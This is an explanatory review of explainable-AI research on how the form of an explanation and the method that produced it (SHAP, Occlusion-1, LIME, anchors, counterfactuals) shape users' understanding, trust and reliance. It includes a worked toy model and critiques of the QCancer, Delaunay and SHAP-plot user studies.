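# How the form of an AI explanation and the method that produced it affect what users think of it

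## Form, method and perception: the terms and a worked example

Banks, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, which patient needs a scan and who is released before trial. Such a model is a function that a computer has fitted to past cases. It takes facts about a person and returns a score or a verdict. Many of these functions are too large for anyone to read. Explainable AI is the field that tries to show people why a model gave its output. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) traces this effort back to MYCIN and NEOMYCIN, rule-based medical programs of the 1970s and early 1980s.

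What a person sees in an explanation depends on two choices. The generation method is the procedure that produces the explanation's content, such as reading the coefficients of a simple formula or running a separate program that probes a complicated model from outside. The representation form is the way that content is presented, including its length, its layout and whether it appears as a chart, a sentence, a rule, a table, a tree or a dialogue. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) make much the same distinction between "content" and "format" in studying QCancer, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and history. The distinction matters because either choice may change how well people think they understand a system and how far they trust it, whether or not they have learned anything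 about it.

An explanation's form and method usually come together. Feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, is nearly always shown as a picture. The *API Reference* for SHAP, a popular attribution method with its own software library, lists bar, waterfall, scatter, heatmap and force plots. For a single prediction, the documentation offers the waterfall plot, whose bars step from an average prediction to the one being explained. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced another attribution method, LIME, with a bar chart of word weights.

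A counterfactual explanation states what change to the inputs would have changed the output. These explanations were first written as sentences. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define them as statements that follow a set pattern. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is refused a loan and told that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Rule-based explanations are also written as text, in lines of IF and THEN.

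These pairings of method and form are not mathematically necessary. The counterfactual toolkit DiCE, for example, shows its results as a table with the changed features highlighted, and its package page mentions explanations in English only as a planned feature. But anyone who compares the default outputs of SHAP and a counterfactual method will probably also be comparing a chart with a sentence or a table.

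### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that its own workings can serve as the explanation. Points systems, short rule lists and small decision trees are the usual examples. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes a three-rule model that uses age and number of past crimes to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin says it is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that is widely used in US courts and needs more than 130 factors.

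A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after training, usually because people can't understand the model by reading it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) accept that a simple model is its own best explanation. They offer SHAP for complex models, which need a simpler approximation to explain them.

How good a post-hoc explanation is depends partly on its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model computes. Rosenfeld and Richardson use "transparent" only when the explanation is readable and its logic is the same as the model's. Rudin, who argues for interpretable models wherever the stakes are high, holds that a post-hoc explanation can never match the model completely, because it would then be the model and nobody would need the original. This is right about explanations that try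 to reproduce a whole model, but less clearly right about small claims such as "With a higher income you would have got the loan", which can be exactly true of a model that no human could read.

Rudin also warns that an explanation can match a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model produces them. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions from race alone, but it would be a false account of how the first model computes them.

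Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, and a global one covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Showing an interpretable model in full gives a global explanation, while SHAP and LIME usually explain one decision at a time.

"Interpretable" and "post-hoc" are not opposites, because "interpretable" describes a model and "post-hoc" describes a procedure. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, point out that post-hoc methods also work on interpretable models such as decision trees. Even when a model is a formula that anyone can read, two methods can give different explanations of it that are both true. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a model that calculates an investor's capital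 after ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. Going by the coefficients, the second investment matters almost ten times as much. But if an investor puts 10,000 into the first and 100 into the second, the first contributes 10,500 to the final capital and the second contributes 1,000.

### A model with two inputs

The methods are easiest to compare on a model small enough to show in full. This one predicts the risk of a disease from two yes/no inputs, A and B.

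| Has A | Has B | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 5% |
| yes | no | 15% |
| no | yes | 20% |
| yes | yes | 60% |

The four rows are the whole model. Anyone who can read the table can predict every output the model will ever give. (The trick does not scale. QCancer's prediction for one type of cancer uses 15 inputs, and even if all of them were yes/no questions the table would need 32,768 rows.)

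A person with both A and B has a predicted risk of 60%, which is 55 points higher than that of a person with neither. A alone adds 10 points, and B alone adds 15. The other 30 appear only when the two occur together. Any attribution method has to allocate those 30 points, and A's share of the rise depends on how it does so.

Occlusion-1 has the simplest rule. It resets one input at a time to a baseline value, here "no", leaves everything else alone, and records how far the output falls. Ancona and colleagues gave the method this name. In symbols, where f is the model, x the person's inputs and b the baseline:

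$$\mathrm{Occ}_i = f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = b_i]})$$

Without A the risk would be 20%, so A gets 60 − 20 = 40 points. Without B it would be 15%, so B gets 45. These scores add up to 85 points, although the risk rose by only 55. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) explains that Occlusion-1 gives the full effect of an interaction to every input that takes part in it. In this example, it counts the shared 30 points twice.

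The overshoot can be much larger in real use. One fictional patient in the QCancer study is a 65-year-old smoker with a predicted risk of 31.9%. Rago and colleagues list the six largest Occlusion-1 figures for this patient, from 30.8 points for difficulty swallowing to a small reduction for body mass index. These six figures add up to about 108 points.

SHAP divides the rise so that nothing is left over. The idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way of sharing out a team's winnings. Start from the baseline, switch the person's own values in one after another, and note how much the output changes when input i arrives. Do this for every possible order and take the average. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write it as

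$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all d inputs, and S ranges over every subset of inputs that excludes i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the person's values and the rest are set to the baseline. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

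Two inputs can arrive in two orders, and each order counts for half. A adds 10 points if it arrives first (from 5% to 15%) and 40 if it arrives second (from 20% to 60%), so it gets the average, 25. B adds 15 or 45 and gets 30. Together they get 55, the full rise from 5% to 60%. Lundberg and Lee call this adding-up property local accuracy. They prove that only one formula satisfies it along with two other conditions: an absent input gets no credit, and an input whose effect grows never loses credit.

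SHAP values can add up to the exact total and still leave out part of how the model works. A different table could keep 5% and 60% at the ends but have 30% for A alone and 35% for B alone. In that model, A always adds 25 points and B always adds 30, with no interaction. SHAP returns 25 and 30 for this model too, so a patient who sees only those two numbers cannot tell which of the two models produced them.

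The attribution also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is somebody who already has A, the rise to be explained for the same person is 45 points, and SHAP attributes all of it to B. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Lundberg and Lee define the baseline as an average prediction, while Rago and colleagues use a fixed one, a healthy 40-year-old man or woman who does not smoke.

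LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with copies closer to the original counting for more. The weights in that sum are the explanation. If the fit treats all four rows of the small table equally, A gets 25 and B gets 30, the same as under SHAP, though the fitted sum then predicts 52.5% for this person instead of the model's 60%. As the rows nearest to the person count for more, the weights move towards 40 and 45, the Occlusion-1 figures. LIME's explanation therefore depends on how much more the nearby copies count, a setting that Lundberg and Lee describe as heuristic.

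*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduces a method that produces rules called anchors. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same verdict, whatever the other inputs are, with "almost always" set at 95%. The definition requires a verdict, so suppose a clinic refers everyone for whom the small model gives 50% or above. "IF A and B THEN refer" is then an anchor, because everyone with both A and B is referred. "IF A THEN refer" is an anchor only if nearly everyone with A also has B.

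A counterfactual for the same person might be: "Your risk is 60%. If you did not have A, and nothing else were different, it would be 20%." An equally short one could give the person's risk without B, which would be 15%. Wachter and colleagues prefer the smallest possible changes, but they also think several different counterfactuals will often help more than one, since the person may not be able to make the smallest change.

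### The same content in different forms

Now hold the method still and change only the form. As a chart, with one block for every five points, the Occlusion-1 numbers look like this:

```
A  ████████   40
B  █████████  45
```

The same figures can be written as a sentence, "Having A raises this person's risk by 40 points compared with not having it, and having B raises it by 45," or as a counterfactual, "Without A this person's risk would be 20%; without B it would be 15%." If the 60% is already on the screen, the three versions carry the same information, because 60 − 40 is 20 and 60 − 45 is 15. Rago and colleagues likewise showed the Occlusion-1 figures for their patients to some people as bars and to others as lines of text.

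Or keep the chart and change the method to SHAP:

```
A  █████   25
B  ██████  30
```

The person, the model and the kind of picture are the same as before, but a different procedure produced the numbers. A reader who does not know which procedure was used will get a different idea of how much A matters.

So form and method can vary separately, but some methods are hard to present in some forms. Rago and colleagues never tested SHAP as text because they could not find wording that was both true to the method and readable. With two inputs, such wording is just about possible: "averaged over the two orders in which A and B could be added, A accounts for 25 points." With 15 inputs, the average for each one covers 16,384 comparisons, and a sentence describing that would probably not help a patient.

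Explanations can also differ in a third way, the amount of information they give. The sentence "Both A and B raise the risk, B slightly more" is based on the same method as the charts but gives less information. Designers often make cuts like this. For example, the QCancer explanations show only the six largest of 15 contributions, and LIME for text keeps a fixed number of words. The four-row table gives more information than the other explanations. A reader can use it to work out the Occlusion-1 figures, the SHAP figures and both counterfactuals, but can't rebuild the table from any one of these.

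### Understanding, trust and how studies measure them

Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand the system or the explanation. Rago and colleagues asked people to rate it on a scale from 0 to 10. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* and found that many other researchers ask whether people agree with a statement such as "I understand this decision algorithm".

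Tested understanding is how well people answer questions that have right answers. Rong and colleagues describe forward simulation as one of the most prominent tests. In it, participants see a new case and predict the model's output. Other tests ask people to change the inputs until the verdict changes, name the features the model uses, or spot the cases where it will be wrong. Rago and colleagues used a narrower test, which measured whether people had understood the explanation by asking them to pick the correct one of four descriptions of what the percentages meant.

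Reading an explanation correctly and predicting the model correctly are different skills, as the small model shows. Suppose users have to predict the risk of a person who has A but not B. Someone with the Occlusion-1 chart will probably subtract B's 45 points from the 60 and answer 15%, which is right. Someone who does the same with the SHAP chart subtracts 30 and answers 30%, twice the true figure. For a person with neither A nor B, subtracting the points for both gives the right answer with the SHAP chart (60 − 55 = 5%), but minus 25% with the Occlusion-1 chart. A researcher could make either method score better by choosing the question, so a test score means little without knowing which questions were used.

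Reported trust is how much people say they trust the system or the explanation. Some studies measure it with an established questionnaire, most commonly Trust in Automation, and others with a single statement or rating. It matters whether the question is about the system or the explanation, because a person could reasonably trust an explanation that reveals a bad model. Rago and colleagues asked participants how much they would trust the explanation.

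Reliance is how often people follow the system's output in their own decisions. The usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's decision matches the model's. Löfström and colleagues describe trust as an attitude that shapes an intention, which in turn leads to reliance as behaviour, though the attitude may not produce the intention, or the intention the behaviour. More reliance is not necessarily better, because someone who accepts every output of an imperfect model also accepts its mistakes. Researchers therefore look separately at agreement with wrong outputs, where a high rate indicates overtrust, and agreement with correct ones, where a low rate indicates undertrust. Agreement may also reflect how persuasive an explanation is, regardless of its merits.

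### When form, method and amount of information change together

Suppose an experimenter shows one group of patients a SHAP bar chart and another group a counterfactual sentence, and the second group reports better understanding. Those patients may have found words easier than bars, found a "what if" easier to grasp than an average over orderings, or liked getting one fact instead of two. The ratings cannot separate these possible causes because the form, the method and the number of facts all changed together, a problem statisticians call confounding.

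A study in the *Anchors* paper has this problem, although it is careful in other ways. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's outputs on new cases after seeing either LIME explanations or anchors. Students could answer "I don't know". On an income dataset, after a single explanation, the predictions they did make were right 100% of the time with anchors and 68.3% of the time with LIME, and each prediction took 13 seconds with anchors and 28.5 seconds with LIME. Students also made fewer predictions with anchors, on 43% of cases compared with 89% with LIME. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

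The two kinds of explanation were similar in size, with at most five terms each for LIME and between one and five for anchors. But anchors were rules and LIME explanations were sets of weights, different procedures had produced them, and only anchors made clear which cases they covered. The authors credit this clear coverage and the ease of applying a rule. They may well be right, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because nobody saw LIME's content written as a rule, or weights with a note on where they apply.

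Comparisons between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations are especially likely to mix up the effects of form, method and content. The four-row table and the chart of two SHAP bars differ in all three. The table is the model itself, while the bars come from a separate calculation. The table's four predictions cover everyone, while the bars show two contributions for one person. If people rate the table higher, any of these differences, or a mixture of them, could be the cause. Recruiting more participants would make the measured gap between the ratings more precise but wouldn't identify its cause. To find the cause, an experimenter has to vary one of the three and hold the other two fixed, for example by showing the same Occlusion-1 numbers once as bars and once as text.

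## Experiments that vary form and method separately

An experimenter can separate the effects of form and method by crossing them, which means presenting each method's explanations in every form and comparing all the combinations. Form is responsible for a difference if text does better than charts whichever method produced the content, and method is responsible if one method does better than another in both text and charts. A crossed design can also detect an interaction, such as text helping with one method and hurting with another.

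Two experiments come close to this plan. Rago and colleagues tested three of the four combinations of two methods and two forms. Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Rennes, tested all six combinations of three methods and two forms. Both experiments used only post-hoc explanations, so they compared post-hoc methods only with each other, and no participant saw an interpretable model in full.

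### SHAP and Occlusion-1 for a cancer calculator

The QCancer experiment followed two earlier studies. In the first, British general practitioners saw QCancer's estimates for fictional patients. Their inclination to refer the patient shifted 26% of the time, but they reversed their decision only 3% of the time. The second study added a bar chart of how heavily each input weighed in the estimate, based on the coefficients of QCancer's own regression formula. Doctors who saw the chart made no more use of the estimate than doctors who saw the estimate alone. They may have found the chart hard to understand, so Rago and colleagues, two of whom had worked on both earlier studies, tested whether a simpler method or a different form would be easier to follow.

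Participants were recruited in two groups: 99 members of the public through Prolific, a website for paid survey work, and 69 medical students through university mailing lists. Each participant read about four fictional patients and saw QCancer's estimate of each patient's risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer, which was below 2% for two patients and above 2% for the other two. Participants saw a SHAP chart for two of the patients. For the other two, half the participants saw an Occlusion-1 chart and half saw Occlusion-1 text, with lines such as "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%". Participants rated their understanding and trust after each patient. As an attention check, they also had to name the most important input for each patient. Five members of the public got this wrong every time and were excluded, leaving 94.

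Each participant therefore compared SHAP charts with one alternative, but no one saw Occlusion-1 in both forms or SHAP as text. The table gives the differences between ratings, in points on the 0–10 scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A difference is statistically significant if its interval excludes zero. The regressions used to estimate these differences account for some people giving higher ratings throughout and some patients' explanations being easier than others.

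| Comparison | Understanding, public | Understanding, students | Trust, public | Trust, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 (both forms) over SHAP chart | 0.45 [0.16, 0.73] | 0.58 [0.18, 0.98] | 0.44 [0.17, 0.70] | 0.38 [0.02, 0.75] |
| Occlusion-1 chart over SHAP chart | 0.04 [−0.37, 0.45] | 0.51 [−0.07, 1.09] | 0.39 [−0.03, 0.80] | 0.57 [0.04, 1.10] |
| Occlusion-1 text over SHAP chart | 0.80 [0.42, 1.19] | 0.67 [0.18, 1.16] | 0.46 [0.12, 0.81] | 0.23 [−0.25, 0.71] |
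| Occlusion-1 text over Occlusion-1 chart | 1.06 [0.19, 1.94] | −0.09 [−0.97, 0.79] | 0.36 [−0.50, 1.22] | −0.37 [−1.21, 0.48] |

(Rago and colleagues print the bottom right figure without its minus sign, but their average ratings, 6.03 for the chart and 5.66 for the text, put the chart ahead.)

The top row mixes form with method, because half of the Occlusion-1 explanations were text and none of the SHAP explanations were. In that row, both groups said they understood Occlusion-1 better than SHAP and trusted it more. Its values are nearly the average of the two rows below it. The public said they understood the two methods about equally well when both were shown as charts, a difference of only 0.04. The difference rose to 0.80 when Occlusion-1 was shown as text, so almost all of its advantage in the public's ratings of understanding came from the people who read text.

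Rago and colleagues suggest that a preference for text may account for all of Occlusion-1's advantage in perceived understanding. This fits the public's ratings much better than the students'. Students rated Occlusion-1 charts 0.51 points above SHAP charts, not far short of the 0.67-point advantage they gave text. The 0.51-point gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.088), but that isn't evidence that the true gap is zero, because the interval runs from slightly below zero to more than one point. Rago and colleagues also warn that the student sample may have been too small for some of these tests.

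The bottom row of the table is the purest test of form here because it compares text with charts for the same method, but different people rated each form. Some of the 1.06-point gap in the public's understanding could exist only because the text group rated everything more generously. Both groups also rated the SHAP charts, which can serve as a baseline. The text group rated Occlusion-1 higher than the SHAP charts by 0.80 points and the chart group by 0.04, so the gain from text is 0.76 points out of ten (95% interval roughly 0.2 to 1.3). The same calculation for the medical students gives 0.16 points (about −0.6 to 0.9). Text therefore made the public feel that they understood more, but there is no good evidence that it did so for the students.

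The results for trust look different, giving more support to an effect of method than to one of form. When both methods' explanations were shown as charts, both groups trusted Occlusion-1 more, by 0.39 and 0.57 points. Only the students' gap is significant on its own, but the precision-weighted average of the two gaps is 0.46, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.79. Text added almost nothing to trust among the public and may have reduced it among the students.

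The two kinds of chart differed not only in their numbers but also in the short notes on how to read them. The note for SHAP said that a percentage "represents an indicative importance only" and that it was aggregated over various combinations of the other inputs. The note for Occlusion-1 said how the risk would change if that input were reset to its baseline. The word "only" might lower trust in any chart. The difference between the notes is partly due to the methods, because SHAP is hard to describe honestly in a sentence as plain as the one for Occlusion-1. But the note didn't have to include "only", and a SHAP chart with a more confident note might have done better.

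Sixteen comparisons is also a lot for samples of this size. Three of the significant results have p-values between 0.03 and 0.05 and would fail any serious correction for the number of tests: the public rated Occlusion-1 text higher than Occlusion-1 charts, students trusted Occlusion-1 charts more than SHAP charts, and students trusted Occlusion-1 more overall. The finding that the public gave Occlusion-1 text a higher understanding rating than SHAP charts is much more secure.

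### Whether people knew what the numbers meant

After the ratings, Rago and colleagues gave participants the four-way test of what the percentages meant. Someone guessing would be right 25% of the time. The authors report the results as odds, which convert to these percentages:

| Group | Right about SHAP | Right about Occlusion-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 32% | 24% |
| Medical students | 24% | 39% |

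Only the students' score of 39% for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than guessing, and the two methods did not differ significantly in either group. Meanwhile, the average ratings of understanding were between 5.5 and 6.8 out of 10 for every kind of explanation in both groups.

Most participants were paying attention. In the attention check, 72% of the public and 86% of the students correctly named the most important input for at least three of the four patients. They could find the biggest number, and apparently they mistook this for understanding the explanation. Many readers may want no more than this from such a chart, but it isn't enough to work out how a patient's risk would change if one symptom were absent.

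The test has weaknesses that probably made the scores look worse than they should. One of the wrong answers was "The portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature." For SHAP this is close to the truth, and wrong mainly because SHAP divides the rise above the baseline, not the whole risk. The correct answer for SHAP was vaguer and described "representative importance" across different configurations of the other inputs. A participant who roughly understood SHAP could easily have chosen the wrong answer. The authors accept that the task may have been too hard for differences to appear.

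The same wrong answer is much less excusable for Occlusion-1, since the figures for the 65-year-old smoker add up to more than three times the predicted risk. But readers would notice this only if they added up the figures, and there is no sign that many did.

The published analysis leaves out the most useful comparison, between people who saw Occlusion-1 charts and people who saw Occlusion-1 text. Rago and colleagues merged these groups for this test because they considered form irrelevant to recognising the definition. Form may well be relevant, since a sentence that begins "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by" gives the reader at least a hint of what the number measures, and a bar gives less of one. The public felt that they understood text better, but the analysis doesn't show whether they did.

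### Three methods, each as a chart and as text

Delaunay checked eight explanation toolkits and found which form each method usually takes. To separate method from form, Delaunay then made a chart and a text version of each of the three kinds of explanation.

The attributions came from LIME, the rules were anchors, and the counterfactuals came from an algorithm called Growing Fields. They explained the outputs of two small neural networks. One sorted criminal defendants into four levels of reoffending risk, using eight inputs from the COMPAS data, and was right 67% of the time. The other sorted people into four weight categories, from underweight to obese, using 15 inputs about their habits and background, and was right 78% of the time.

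Delaunay drew each rule as a stacked bar, with one block per condition. The length of a block is the confidence that the condition adds. For one person, a family history of obesity predicts "obese" with 50% confidence. An age between 23 and 26 raises this to 71%, and a lack of physical activity raises it to 90%. For counterfactuals, each block represents a change to an input, and its length is how far the change would move the prediction towards another category. The text versions are bulleted lists with one line per input.

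Fitting everything into these shared formats meant altering the methods. A standard counterfactual gives a change and its result, without dividing the result among the inputs that changed. Delaunay's counterfactuals do divide it, which makes them a bit like attributions. Delaunay also rescaled LIME's weights to match the network's predicted probability, because the raw weights may not match it. The methods in this experiment are therefore slightly different from the ones people meet in practice, and probably more like each other. The difficulty of fitting a method's content to a format also kept SHAP text out of the QCancer experiment, where Rago and colleagues left a cell empty rather than adapt the content.

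The 280 participants also came from Prolific, with 140 for each task. Within each task, 20 people were assigned to each of the six combinations of method and form, and another 20 to a control group that saw the network's predictions with no explanation. For each of four cases, participants made their own prediction, rated their confidence in it, and then saw the network's prediction and the explanation. Next, they selected the inputs that the network had used from a list of all the inputs. Finally, they could change their prediction, and they rated their confidence again and how well they understood. After the four cases, they completed longer questionnaires about trust, understanding and satisfaction.

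Delaunay scored the ticks by precision and recall. Precision is the share of a person's ticked inputs that the explanation had named. Recall is the share of the inputs named in the explanation that the person ticked. If the explanation names two inputs and someone ticks three, including only one of those two, their precision is one third and their recall is one half.

The next table gives Delaunay's results as F values. An F value measures the differences between groups relative to the variation among people in the same group, and chance alone would produce values of around 1. One star marks p < 0.05, two stars p < 0.01 and three p < 0.001. "R" is the reoffending task and "O" is the obesity task.

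| Outcome | Method, R | Method, O | Form, R | Form, O | Interaction, R | Interaction, O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, rated after each case | 0.87 | 3.75* | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Understanding, end questionnaire | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Precision | 16.24*** | 31.42*** | 0.13 | 0.05 | 1.12 | 0.35 |
| Recall | 1.58 | 6.37*** | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.74 | 4.99** |
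| Change in confidence | 1.40 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 8.22** | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Trust, end questionnaire | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Switching to the network's prediction | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 3.55* |
| Satisfaction | 0.39 | 1.60 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.60 | 1.49 |
| Time taken | 2.49 | 0.78 | 1.04 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Seven of these 54 values are significant, whereas chance alone would produce two or three. Precision is the only outcome with a significant result in both tasks, and the effect of method on it is far too large to be due to chance. In the obesity task, median precision was about 0.9 for rules, above 0.5 for attributions and around 0.3 for counterfactuals. The counterfactual group did no better than the control group, which had seen no explanation. Form made no difference to precision.

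### What the precision score measures

The score compares what people ticked with the explanation, not with the network, so it can't show that people understand a network best through rules and hardly at all through counterfactuals. Delaunay comes close to claiming this, concluding that rules are the most effective way to explain how an AI system works inside.

The question was which inputs the network had used, and the obesity network takes in all 15. For the person in Delaunay's illustration, the counterfactual named two inputs, the rule named three, and the attribution named five. Someone who read the counterfactual and ticked all 15 would have scored 2/15, or 0.13, even though that is a defensible answer about the network.

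A counterfactual also implies nothing about the inputs it leaves out. "If you had exercised more, the prediction would have been different" is compatible with diet mattering a great deal. An anchor implies that the inputs it leaves out aren't needed for the verdict, because its conditions are supposed to be enough on their own. Ticking extra inputs therefore shows a misunderstanding after an anchor but not after a counterfactual. Delaunay recognises most of this, pointing out that people who saw counterfactuals could not know whether other inputs played a part and probably filled the gap with their own ideas about obesity. Delaunay also suggests that what-if questions would have suited counterfactuals better.

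The advantage of rules over attributions is harder to explain away. People ticking inputs at random would average a precision of 0.20 for a rule that names three of 15 inputs and 0.33 for an attribution that names five. Rules scored much higher even though guessing favored attributions. People do seem to take in the inputs named in a rule more reliably, but the experiment didn't test whether they could then predict the network's output for a new person.

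The only evidence in either experiment that form affects tested understanding comes from recall. In the obesity task, people who saw attributions or rules picked out more of the named inputs when the explanation was text than when it was a chart, while people who saw counterfactuals picked out more with charts. This interaction was fairly strong (F = 4.99), but it did not appear in the reoffending task (F = 0.74). Delaunay suggests that effects were generally weaker in that task because the reoffending data has fewer inputs and because participants were less likely to already have firm ideas about what makes someone reoffend than about what makes someone obese.

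### Confidence, trust and reliance

Form had one significant effect of its own. In the obesity task, people who saw charts gained more confidence between their first and final predictions than people who saw text. Delaunay takes this as evidence that charts inspire more trust, and suggests that charts look complicated and so seem to have taken more work. That could be right, but the experiment didn't measure how complicated people thought the charts were or how much work they thought went into them.

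The evidence for the effect itself is weak. The table has 18 tests of form, and at the usual threshold about one should be significant by chance. An F of 8.22 corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.005, which is lower than that of a typical false positive but would not be significant after a strict correction for 18 tests. In the reoffending task, F was 0.04, so the charts had no visible effect on confidence there.

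It's also questionable whether this outcome measures trust, because participants rated their confidence in their own prediction. That confidence can rise because they trust the network, because the network happened to agree with them, or because a second look at the case made them surer. Delaunay did find that participants who gained more confidence also switched to the network's prediction more often, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.49 in the two tasks, so the measure is related to reliance. But when participants answered direct questions about their trust in the system in the final questionnaire, form made no difference in either task.

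The only significant result for switching was an interaction between form and method in the obesity task. Counterfactuals persuaded more people to switch when they were text, and rules did so when they were charts. The recall scores showed the opposite pattern; text helped people pick out the inputs in a rule but made this harder for counterfactuals. Delaunay interprets this to mean that people tend to trust an explanation more when they understand it less.

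The evidence for this finding is weak, though it would be important if it held up. Switching only counts where a person's first prediction differed from the network's, which happened in 61% of cases in the obesity task. With 20 people and four cases each, that leaves around 49 decisions for each combination of method and form, and the pattern depends on comparing these small groups. The pattern also appeared in only one of the two tasks. People who saw no explanation were among the most likely to switch, so the explanations did little to increase reliance and may have reduced it.

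Two of Delaunay's results seem more solid to me than the trade-off, and both concern ratings.

Perceived understanding did not correlate with precision or recall, whether it was measured after each case or at the end. The end questionnaires showed no differences between methods or forms in trust, understanding or satisfaction in either task. Delaunay thinks four cases may be too few for people to form an opinion of a system. The written comments suggest that a general questionnaire may also be unable to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. When asked what was good and bad about the explanation, some people in the control group answered without seeming to notice that they hadn't been given one, and one wrote that it was easy to read.

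### Why one experiment favours text and the other charts

The public in the QCancer experiment preferred text in ratings of understanding, while charts did more than text to raise the confidence of Delaunay's obesity group in their own predictions. These results are compatible, because a plain list can be easier to follow than a chart and still do less to make people sure of their answer.

The two experiments' results hardly conflict where their questions were similar. In both, participants rated their understanding right after an explanation. Rago and colleagues found that text helped the public but not the students, and Delaunay found no effect of form in either task. Neither experiment found a significant difference between text and charts in participants' answers to direct questions about trust.

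Delaunay's null results are also weaker evidence against an advantage for text than they look. The QCancer text advantage of 0.76 points is about a third of a standard deviation. Delaunay's two tasks each had 60 people seeing charts and 60 seeing text, which gave roughly a 40% chance in each of detecting an effect of that size, so missing a real effect in both tasks would not be surprising.

Whether participants could compare different kinds of explanation may also matter. Everyone in the QCancer experiment saw two kinds, and those who got text also saw SHAP charts. Delaunay's participants saw only one kind. People who have just struggled with a chart will probably rate a text explanation higher than people who have seen only text.

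The experiments also used different kinds of chart. The QCancer charts were ordinary attribution bars. Delaunay's had a coloured background marking the four categories, so that readers could see which way each input pushed the prediction. They also included a paragraph of guidance that 20 people had checked beforehand. A well-annotated chart may have more in common with good text than with a bare set of bars. Each experiment tested only one chart design for each method, so neither result can be generalised to charts as a whole.

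For feature attributions, text did better than charts on perceived understanding among members of the public in the QCancer experiment and on recall in Delaunay's obesity task. Rago and colleagues also cite an experiment by Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert in which lay users preferred visual explanations but misread them more easily than text. It is therefore reasonable to expect a short written list to serve lay readers of attributions at least as well as a bar chart, though the QCancer and obesity results each came from only one of the experiment's two samples or tasks.

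Studies that show two methods in different forms and credit one method with better ratings deserve some suspicion. Among members of the public in the QCancer study, nearly all of the apparent advantage in understanding disappeared when both methods were shown as charts. The evidence does not justify a general rule that text is clearer or that charts are more trustworthy. Method had its clearest effect on which inputs people could name, though that score depended heavily on what it means for each kind of explanation to leave an input out.

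Rago and colleagues could fill part of this gap with data they already have, the definition-test answers from people who saw Occlusion-1 as a chart and from people who saw it as text. Analysing the two groups separately would show whether the public, who felt they understood the text better, were any more likely to know what its numbers meant.

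## Experiments that change the shape of one kind of explanation

Some researchers use a single kind of explanation, such as SHAP values or counterfactuals, and vary only its plot, layout, range or length. They can't rank methods this way, but they can test details of form that wouldn't fit in a crossed design. However, changing the shape of an explanation often adds information, so readers may do better simply because they know more.

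### Bars, waterfalls and force plots

In SHAP's software, a bar chart gives each input a bar to the left or right of zero. A waterfall plot joins the bars end to end, starting from the average prediction, so readers can see them add up. A force plot puts them in one horizontal strip, with the inputs that raise the prediction on one side and those that lower it on the other.

In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) expected people to learn more from the two richer plots. They trained a model to predict house prices in 1970s Boston from 12 inputs and recruited 267 Prolific users, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each person saw two of the three plots, each for a different house, and answered nine questions about each. Two questions were about which inputs mattered most, four about whether inputs raised or lowered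 the price, and three about the combined effect of several inputs. A waterfall plot should help most with combined effects.

The regression results convert to these chances of a right answer for a typical participant, averaged over the order in which people saw the plots:

| Question type | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important inputs | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Raising or lowering the price | 44% | 47% | 44% |
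| Combined effects | 49% | 56% | 40% |

People were clearly worse at finding the most important inputs with the force plot than with the bar chart, and they also took longer on those questions. Across all nine questions, scores were about six percentage points lower with the force plot. The gap disappeared among people who saw the force plot second, perhaps because they had already learned what to look for from a bar chart or waterfall plot.

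Collaris and colleagues found no benefit from the waterfall plot and tentatively recommend bar charts. The recommendation is reasonable, but their regression doesn't rule out a modest benefit. It compares the two charts on the "most important inputs" questions, then tests whether the gap differs for the other question types. Neither test directly addresses the 7-point gap on combined effects, the one that matters most for a waterfall plot. People who saw the waterfall plot second also did somewhat better with it than with bars on the two harder types.

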